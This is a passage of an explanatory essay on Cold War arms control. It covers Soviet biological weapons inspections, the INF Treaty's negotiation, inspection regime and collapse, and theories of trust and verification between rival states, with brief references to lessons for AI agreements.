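American and British experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. David Kelly, a British inspector, described the visits in the yearbook that contains Rissanen (2002). Months of negotiation over access had given the Soviet side time to clean up. Soviet officials closed some rooms on the pretext of quarantine and gave false explanations for the equipment in others. That December a Soviet team toured four American sites, saw the derelict remains of the old programme and claimed the United States was holding the programme in reserve.

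Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and in April he ordered the programme to end. In September Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, in which Russia said it had stopped offensive research and cut the staff of its military biological programmes by half. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia also agreed to unlimited access to its non-military sites. The three governments left visits to military sites for working groups to consider.

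Western teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament. They found evidence of illegal activity since 1975, but they could not explore freely. Two of the sites shared their grounds with other suspect organizations, and the Russians counted a visit to each of these neighbours as one of the four agreed visits.

Russia had insisted that the visits be mutual, and in early 1994 its officials went to three American sites and one British one. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice President Gore personally intervened. As Kelly points out, mutual visits kept the process going but also moved attention away from the country that had cheated.

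The process broke down over Russia's military laboratories. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules before anyone could enter, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. No Western team ever entered the Russian military laboratories. The exchanges ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington did not answer. Kelly blames a shared lack of resolve, since Western governments had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed. CISSM puts more of the blame on Yeltsin, who promised to dismiss the officials responsible and never did.

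Other countries tried to add inspections to the treaty itself, including randomly selected visits and rapid investigations (Klotz 2019). The United States pulled out of the talks in 2001. Its ambassador, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), said the traditional approach was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, the main objections were that inspections would miss cheating, let cheats claim compliance and expose the secrets of companies and defense laboratories. Kelly thinks Pfizer's anger over the 1994 visits contributed to the US refusal.

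### Did the biological treaty still do good?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines past treaties for lessons about AI, which, like biology, has both civilian and military uses. It concludes that the lack of verification undermined the convention. Defenders of the convention can answer that it made biological weapons illegitimate, since Soviet leaders hid their programme and never tried to justify it. The convention also gave Western governments a legal standard to hold Soviet leaders to in 1990, and the pressure that followed helped bring about Yeltsin's admission and the dismantling of some facilities. Russia still denies having biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

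The claim that the treaty ended declared programmes is weaker. Nixon gave up the American weapons more than two years before the signing, and Britain had quietly given up its own even earlier. The treaty did not cause either decision, though it may have made it harder for a later president to restart the American programme.

The norm also did little to restrain a government that expected to keep its violations secret. The Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades, and its leaders came under serious pressure only after a defector came forward. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) warned that any hostile use of these weapons by a major state could destroy the norm. The Soviet violation did less damage because it stayed hidden and did not involve using the weapons.

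Without inspections, innocent countries also have trouble clearing themselves. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal biological laboratories and took the matter to the Security Council. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, this was the first time in 47 years any country had used the treaty's complaint procedure.

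## The 1987 INF Treaty and on-site inspection

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors out of its military sites or offered only a few token visits a year. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, it agreed to let American officers count its missiles, watch their destruction and live beside one of its missile factories. The treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that no earlier American treaty had allowed either country's inspectors on the other's soil.

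### The missiles in Europe, 1979–1985

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, puts its range at about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach targets throughout western Europe. NATO's nearest equivalent, the Pershing I, had a quarter of that range. The United States could threaten to answer an attack on Europe with missiles based at home, but a former Carter administration official, writing for SMA, recalls the fear that Moscow would not believe the threat.

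In 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries, and to offer negotiations at the same time. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. The Soviet Union refused to give up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the cancellation of a planned deployment.

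The first American missiles reached Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. That same month NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and historians still disagree about whether leaders in Moscow feared a real attack. According to a chronology in the CIA's files, talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

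### From Reykjavik to the signing

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and again in Reykjavik in October 1986, where they came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. They also settled on a limit for intermediate-range missiles of 100 warheads per side, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev would accept this only as part of a package that also restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the package was aimed at "killing" SDI.

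In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, that the package was blocking progress. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, studied their remarks and recommended separating the issues. His main argument, according to the National Security Archive's summary (2019), was that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before he left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a bold offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

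The Politburo discussed the idea on 26 February. Andrei Gromyko, who had delivered the Soviet answer to the Baruch Plan in 1946, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. He called this "a step backwards" but thought new conditions justified it. Two days later the Soviet Union announced it would accept a separate INF agreement. The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March, and by July Moscow had agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021).

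George Shultz, the US secretary of state, met Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April. Shultz wanted the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles as well, including the new SS-23, which the Soviets said could fly only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev agreed, and the Soviet Union later destroyed 239 SS-23s, which angered many officers. Gorbachev also offered to abolish both intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Shultz did not seem to grasp the offer, probably because his instructions did not cover it. NATO endorsed the same idea in June, and Gorbachev announced it as Soviet policy in July.

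West Germany still had 72 old Pershing IA missiles with American warheads. The United States refused to bargain over an ally's missiles, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised in August to scrap them once the superpowers had carried out their treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and the US Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5.

### Why Moscow accepted unequal cuts

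The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and more than two-thirds of them were Soviet.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 | 1,566 |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 | 1,126 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 2,692 |

The difference in warheads was even greater, because each SS-20 carried three and each American missile carried one. But an SS-20 could hit Paris and not Washington, while the new American missiles could strike the Soviet Union, and a Pershing II would arrive within minutes. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes the treaty partly to Soviet fear of a surprise strike on command centres in Moscow. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet military supported the treaty because the American missiles seemed so dangerous, although many officers objected to giving up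 the shorter-range missiles.

Gorbachev also hoped to sign a treaty in 1988 that would halve both sides' long-range weapons, and an early success would help him do that. In July 1987 he told the Politburo that the INF cuts would be uneven, but argued that they were worth it to clear Europe of nuclear weapons.

The United States removed a threat to its allies and gave up missiles it had deployed mainly to counter that threat. China benefited without signing the treaty, since the Soviet Union had stationed 162 SS-20s in Asia to threaten it. Critics in Washington, including Kissinger and former President Nixon, complained that the treaty left western Europe facing larger Soviet armies with fewer nuclear weapons to deter them. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles and arm them with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him.

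### "Anytime, anywhere"

In March 1987, the United States presented a verification plan that was probably the most sweeping any government had ever proposed in arms negotiations. It would have let inspectors visit any suspect site at short notice, with no right for the host to refuse. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* said the Soviets could in principle ask to visit CIA headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to visit KGB headquarters. The official expected this threat to keep both sides reasonable.

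Some American hard-liners supported the inspection plan because they expected Moscow to reject it. But Gorbachev told Shultz in April that he would go further than the Americans had asked. The FBI, the CIA and several NATO allies then began to worry about what Soviet inspectors might see. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of them in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Weinberger said Moscow might use inspections to learn about American technology unrelated to the treaty.

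On 25 August the American delegation in Geneva presented a much narrower plan. It kept surprise inspections, but at fewer sites, and no longer called for stationing inspectors at missile factories. *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials said the change was possible because both sides would now give up all their missiles instead of keeping 100 warheads each.

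A total ban on a class of missiles is easier to verify than a ceiling. Finding a single missile proves a violation of a ban, whereas an inspector who finds one under a ceiling needs an accurate count of all the others to know whether it is permitted. A country that keeps some missiles also needs crews, bases, repair shops and test flights, all of which can hide illegal missiles among legal ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that maintaining or improving the banned missiles would require test flights at banned ranges, which the other side could detect from outside the country.

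But the total ban only partly explains the American retreat, because officials had openly said they also worried about spying. For forty years the United States had treated Soviet objections to inspection as a sign of bad faith. US officials made much the same objections when American factories faced the same scrutiny. In December 1987 Akhromeev offered inspections to count the weapons on each bomber under a future treaty on long-range arms, and Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, replied, "We cannot agree to that."

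Factory monitoring returned to the negotiations before the signing. Votkinsk, the Soviet plant that assembled the SS-20, would stay open because it also made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. Both missiles travelled on trucks and looked similar, so inspectors had to make sure nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside the slightly larger SS-25, according to The Moscow Times (2012). On 24 November, in the last minutes of a negotiating session, the Soviet side accepted an American offer to open two American plants in return for access to similar Soviet ones. A senior American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) said the Soviets had thought the Americans were bluffing and would never let inspectors into American factories.

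### How the inspections worked

Verification began with each government giving the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with the location of each site. The two sides updated the lists when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months after that. They also had to give at least 30 days' notice before destroying missiles, and report any movement of missiles between sites within 48 hours of its completion.

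Inspectors then checked the lists. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the treaty provided for five types of on-site inspection.

| Type | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Compare what was at each site with the declared figures |
| Elimination | 1988–1991 | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers |
| Close-out | After a site shut down | Confirm that banned activity there had ended |
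| Short notice | 1988–2001 | Return to declared and former sites, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10 |
| Continuous monitoring | 1988–2001 | Watch everything large enough to hold a missile leave one factory |

For the baseline inspections, ten-person American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five allied countries. Inspectors mostly counted objects and measured their length, and host-country escorts stayed with them throughout. Washington took the risk of spying seriously. The Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, set up in January 1988, had a deputy director for counterintelligence chosen by the head of the FBI, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Officials expected the agency to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million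 a year.

Each side had three years to destroy its missiles. Because the Soviet Union had more to destroy, the treaty set a common interim limit instead of requiring equal reductions at each step. After 29 months, neither side could keep intermediate-range missiles able to carry more than 200 warheads in total, and both then had to reach zero. Crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles in front of inspectors from the other side. In May 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s at Kapustin Yar. The cover of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows the American and Soviet team leaders signing the report together.

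The treaty did not require either country to destroy nuclear warheads. Technicians removed them before the missiles reached the inspectors, and each government kept its own. Inspectors could identify a missile from its size and shape, but counting warheads would have taken them much closer to weapon designs.

Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the factory in Votkinsk, and as many Soviet inspectors could live at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They watched the gates and the fence around the clock. They could look at the outside of vehicles, measure and weigh their contents, and check for tunnels. Later treaties made less use of such monitors. Baker notes that the 2010 New START treaty dropped them, reportedly because they cost a lot and added little.

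While the inspections were still going on, the Federation of American Scientists reported that American inspectors had made 452 visits, in addition to their permanent presence at Votkinsk. By then, the American agency had escorted 270 foreign teams at sites in the United States and western Europe.

Inspectors could visit only sites that the two governments had declared. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director of central intelligence admitted that the regime could not rule out hidden missiles in the Soviet Union. The United States relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites. It could accept the risk of a few hidden SS-20s because they would have added little to the thousands of long-range warheads the Soviet Union still had. They would also have become less useful each year if nobody could train with them or test them openly.

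### Did trust come before inspection?

At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, point out that the phrase leaves open how the two are related. If inspection replaces trust, a demand for more inspectors signals deeper suspicion. But a government may need some trust before it will let inspectors in.

The first reading fits the American side well. Many officials in Reagan's first administration assumed that a communist state would cheat, and treated even its good behaviour as a disguise. In August 1987, Reagan welcomed progress on the treaty while still attacking Soviet conduct in Afghanistan. In November, Robert Gates, deputy director of the CIA, warned that Gorbachev's reforms were only a "breathing space" before the Soviet Union expanded its power again. These officials could support the treaty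 without trusting Gorbachev, because the United States could send inspectors to count Soviet missiles.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that the second reading explains Gorbachev's conduct. Inspections would reveal Soviet secrets, and a failed negotiation would leave him vulnerable to his rivals at home. They think he accepted both risks because meeting Reagan had convinced him that Reagan would not exploit them. At Geneva in 1985, he and Reagan promised not to seek military superiority. In 1986, Gorbachev ordered his negotiators at a conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections of military activities in Europe. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed this, and Akhromeev accused the chief Soviet negotiator of treason. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev said that after Reykjavik, Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in private as he had before.

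The records from 1987 make this account less certain. Yakovlev's memorandum recommended a deal because Reagan was weak, not because he was honest. At the Politburo meeting that separated the issues, Gorbachev complained of "American insolence". In April he met Shultz and accused the administration of "extortion". He told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", but later called it a milestone in his memoirs. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge the contrast, and reply that Gorbachev trusted Reagan's intentions but thought hard-liners might stop him from keeping his promises.

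That distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from memoirs and recollections written after the Cold War had ended well. The records of the Washington summit show a warmer relationship. On the drive to the airport on 10 December, Vice President George H. W. Bush warned Gorbachev to expect unpleasant remarks in the coming election campaign. He had little reason to say this unless he expected Gorbachev to keep the confidence and discount the remarks. A week later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the summit had done more for mutual understanding than Geneva or Reykjavik, and that the leaders had spoken "as equals". He left out of his report Chernyaev's private comments about Reagan's "incompetence" and his suggestion that Bush and others held the real power. By then the treaty may have been building trust as well as depending on it.

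A poor economy alone does not explain why Gorbachev chose to offer more inspection than Washington wanted. Some scholars think the Soviet economy left him no choice, and Wheeler and colleagues agree that economic weakness helped him win support for concessions. But they argue that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have continued the confrontation under the same pressures. This is speculation, since neither man became leader.

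Other scholars say that Gorbachev risked very little, since the Soviet Union kept enough nuclear weapons to deter any attack. Wheeler and colleagues answer that Soviet commanders felt more exposed, as the quarrel over Stockholm shows. That is a fair description of how people in Moscow felt. But if Gorbachev had been wrong about Reagan, the Soviet Union would have lost some secrets and bargaining power, and its long-range missiles would have been as dangerous as before. The treaty is therefore good evidence that trust can persuade a leader to make the first concessions, but much weaker evidence that a state will stake its survival on trust.

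The Reagan administration rarely matched Gorbachev's concessions, but it avoided exploiting them. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, recalled three rules. Officials would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and would not gloat when Moscow made concessions. The United States gave up very little by following these rules, and they made it easier for Gorbachev to defend his policy at home.

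### The Russian missile and the end of the treaty

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had provided, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The ban had no end date. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729.

In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly hidden the violation. It first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

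Russia denied this and said the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile container. The United States stayed away, saying a static display could not prove how far the missile could fly. The objection was reasonable, since range depends on fuel and engines that nobody could see from outside.

Moscow made three accusations of its own. It said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, that some of the target missiles used in American defence tests were really intermediate-range missiles, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington rejected all three. The treaty's commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but settled nothing.

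Baker counts the 9M729 case as the only allegation of secret, serious cheating under the three American–Soviet and American–Russian nuclear treaties with extensive inspections, and tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. Inspectors might not have caught the missile even if inspections had still been running, since they could only visit declared sites. American intelligence found it anyway, but much of the evidence was secret, which made it easier for Russia to deny the charge. Gorbachev had eventually given way in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar because he wanted another treaty. After Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 badly damaged relations, the United States had nothing comparable to offer.

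President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He mentioned China as well as Russia, because China was never bound by the ban and had built many missiles with these ranges. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Lanoszka argued that leaving was less dangerous than critics claimed, because limited budgets would restrain a new arms race and both countries would remain vulnerable to each other.

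Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from a launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The Pentagon said the two systems were different, and the test did not show that the Romanian site had ever held cruise missiles. But the test made Russia's complaint about the launchers harder to dismiss.

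## Theories of trust between adversaries

Gorbachev may have let American inspectors in because he had come to trust Reagan, or because he judged that the inspectors could do the Soviet Union little harm. Scholars disagree about how much trust rivals need before they can cooperate, partly because they define trust differently.

### What counts as trust

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that trust is a belief about another person's interests. In his account, which he called "encapsulated interest", you can trust people who want to keep dealing with you because they have a selfish reason to look after your interests. Soviet admirals, for example, valued the yearly meetings under the Incidents at Sea Agreement for the prestige they brought, so American officers could trust them in Hardin's sense without thinking them friendly. If Hardin is right,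 anyone who says that interests, rather than trust, made arms control possible is partly arguing about vocabulary.

Many philosophers use "trust" more narrowly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, some think that trust depends on the other person's goodwill, so you don't trust someone you expect to act selfishly, even if you depend on them and feel sure of the result. The philosopher Katherine Hawley ties trust to commitment instead. If a colleague always brings too much lunch but has never promised you the leftovers, you can rely on getting some but can't complain of betrayal when the colleague stops. Her distinction fits the dispute over the SS-19 missile in the 1970s. Washington had relied on Moscow not to build a missile that large, but Soviet negotiators had refused to commit to a definition of "heavy".

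Another objection to Hardin's account is that it leaves trust with no content of its own. Laurence Becker argued that trust of this kind is just knowledge of other people and power over them, a view that *Trust, Distrust, and Power* describes and rejects as too simple.

Encapsulated interest does not protect a state against cheating that stays hidden. A government can value a relationship and still cheat if it expects never to be caught, as Soviet leaders did under the biological weapons treaty at the height of détente. A state that relies on the other side's interests therefore also needs a way to find out what the other side is doing.

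### Cooperation without trust

Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, attribute much cooperation to arrangements that make it worth each party's while. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, gave the best-known account of how this can work between rivals in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He used a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In an arms control version, two states each decide whether to keep an agreement or cheat, with the following payoffs:

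| Outcome for one state | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats while the other complies | T | 5 |
| Both comply | R | 3 |
| Both cheat | P | 1 |
| It complies while the other cheats | S | 0 |

If the two players play only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. If they keep playing, each can punish cheating in later rounds. Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated games. The winner, a simple program called tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

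How well the threat of punishment works depends on how quickly a state discovers cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the state is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Suppose cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, after which the other side stops cooperating for good. The cheat gets 5 in each of those k rounds and 1 in every later round, while a state that complies gets 3 throughout. Complying pays at least as well when

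δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest δ at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A state with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 would get a total of 10 from complying for ever. Cheating would bring it 7.3 if the other side noticed after one round, but 12.1 if that took three rounds. The same government, with the same interests, would therefore comply in the first case and cheat in the second. American satellites could detect a new missile silo during the many months it took to build, but the Soviet biological weapons programme ran under civilian cover for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

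In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked why states that want only to be safe still end up in arms races. In a security dilemma, the weapons one state buys for its own protection make its rival less safe, and the rival responds by buying more. Jervis thought the dilemma was mildest when defending was easier than attacking and when each side could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He also argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated would harm them less. A missile submarine of that period could survive an attack and retaliate, but its missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the other side's silos, so both superpowers could own such submarines without threatening each other's ability to strike back.

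The best US–Soviet evidence for cooperation without trust probably comes from 1980 to 1986, when each government said it would respect the unratified SALT II limits if the other did. Relations were then about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Wartime evidence supports the same conclusion. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

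Reciprocity can also turn a mistake into an escalation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and accidentally hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. Tit for tat does not distinguish accidents from deliberate acts, so rivals have good reason to want a hotline or a commission where they can explain themselves.

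A more basic objection is that Axelrod's theory is better at explaining how cooperation survives than how it begins. Two states that expect each other to cheat will both cheat, and neither gains by stopping alone. Patience may even delay an agreement, because a state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out for better ones.

### What inspectors might see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that two rivals could stay equally strong for less money if both agreed to build fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can remove that fear by allowing enough monitoring for the other side to discover any cheating at once. Neither would then need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so rarely allow such monitoring.

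In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches it. The first state compares what it could gain from new weapons, less their cost, with what it would lose if the other side found out and ended the deal. The other side can find out either because the programme succeeds and the weapons appear, or because monitoring exposes the work before that. Suppose the programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitoring would expose half of the attempts that don't succeed. The total chance of discovery is then 55 percent. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

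Satellites and spies can sometimes meet this requirement from outside. If they can't, the state faces a transparency–security trade-off, because admitting inspectors or sharing information may teach the other side things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is that access must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They predict an agreement only if some level of access meets both requirements.

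In the model, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase monitoring until cheating had no chance of success, without making the inspected state less secure. The obstacle is that inspection also reveals other information, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore it.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because inspectors have to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse for a secretive state, or for one that makes the weapons next to other things it wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none. The INF ban was easier to check than a ceiling would have been,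 but a few hidden missiles would have mattered little because both countries still had thousands of long-range warheads.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence goes well beyond the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories, for example, could soon switch to making bombers. Inspections might have helped, but British officials feared they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described the country's low military stocks.

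In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that guarded him. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

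Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report that recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could ensure Soviet compliance. They also compare SALT with a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze strategic weapons, and credit SALT's success to better satellites. But the Soviet Union was also far behind in missiles in 1964 and close to parity by 1969, so it would have had good reason to refuse the freeze even if satellites could have verified it perfectly.

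Missiles with several warheads are a harder case for the theory. Radars could have monitored a ban on testing them, with no inspectors and little risk to either side's secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts an agreement in such conditions, but the United States was ahead and did not want to stop. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer to get it with as little spending as possible. But a treaty can do this only if the weaker side accepts inferiority, and the Soviet Union would not. The biological weapons treaty is also a problem for the model, because governments signed it although nobody could check compliance. The Soviet Union then cheated, as the model would predict.

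Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), which discusses agreements on AI, argues that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." It also describes how fear of spying can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's account of the test ban talks, in which instruments limited what anyone could detect, but politicians decided how much doubt was tolerable.

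In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible because its rival becomes less sure what to expect. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to protect themselves with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The INF Treaty, signed two years after Gorbachev took power in 1985, fits the second pattern well.

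### How much trust is enough

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, treats trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A trustworthy state's payoff is 3 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it exploits a partner who cooperates, 1 if neither cooperates, and 0 if the other side exploits it. An untrustworthy state prefers exploitation to mutual cooperation, as players do in the prisoner's dilemma.

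Suppose a trustworthy state thinks the other is also trustworthy with probability p, and that a trustworthy partner would cooperate. Cooperating brings 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while refusing brings 2 or 1. It should cooperate when

p ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

If being exploited would be a disaster (S = −4), the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, so a state can be fairly confident that its rival means well and still be right to refuse.

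A state can try to raise its rival's confidence through a costly signal, an action that a hostile state would be reluctant to copy. Suppose the rival starts with a belief of only 0.30, and that 90 percent of trustworthy states would make a certain concession but only 20 percent of untrustworthy ones would. After seeing the concession, the rival should revise its belief to

(0.30 × 0.90)/(0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27/0.41 = 0.66

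That is enough to justify cooperation when S is 0, but not when S is −4. A second concession, independent of the first and equally hard for a hostile state to copy, would raise the belief to about 0.90, which is enough in both cases.

Monitoring can help even if it doesn't change what the rival believes. If it exposes cheating early enough for a state to protect itself, cheating does the state less harm, so the state needs less trust.

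| Payoff from being exploited (S) | Belief needed | Is 0.30 enough? | Is 0.66 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.83 | No | No |
| −1 | 0.67 | No | Just short |
| 0 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

A government that thinks its rival is probably hostile can still reasonably sign an agreement if monitoring is good enough. Kydd's theory explains how inspection and trust can partly replace each other.

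The main result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do this by making concessions large enough that a hostile state wouldn't make them just to set up a bigger betrayal later, but not so large that they could ruin a friendly state. Kydd argued that states can find a suitable size "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This challenges offensive realism, the view that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must always prepare for the worst.

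Kydd's main US–Soviet evidence is Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which eventually persuaded even suspicious Americans that the Soviet Union had changed. An expansionist leader would have had little reason to give up so much. But the withdrawal is weaker evidence if, as some object, a failing economy left Gorbachev no choice. If weakness would have driven 60 percent of untrustworthy leaders to make the same concession, seeing it would raise the estimated probability that a leader is trustworthy only from 0.30 to 0.39. Kydd's theory also takes a leader's aims as given, so it can't explain why Gorbachev's differed from his predecessors'.

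Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The participants played two rounds in pairs for small sums of money. Each player was either trustworthy or hostile, with payoffs to match, and knew only the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much.

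The results supported Kydd's reasoning but not his optimism. Trustworthy pairs did best when the first-round stakes were moderate, as he predicted. But when players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to end up cooperating, even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for governments facing nuclear weapons, but Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the failures are hard to dismiss. In practice, deep distrust may prevent the gestures that could reduce it.

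### Small steps and the summer of 1963

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a way round this problem, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side should announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side did, and invite but not demand a response. It should keep taking small steps for a while even if the response was slow, and take larger ones if the other side reciprocated. Each step had to leave the country able to defend itself.

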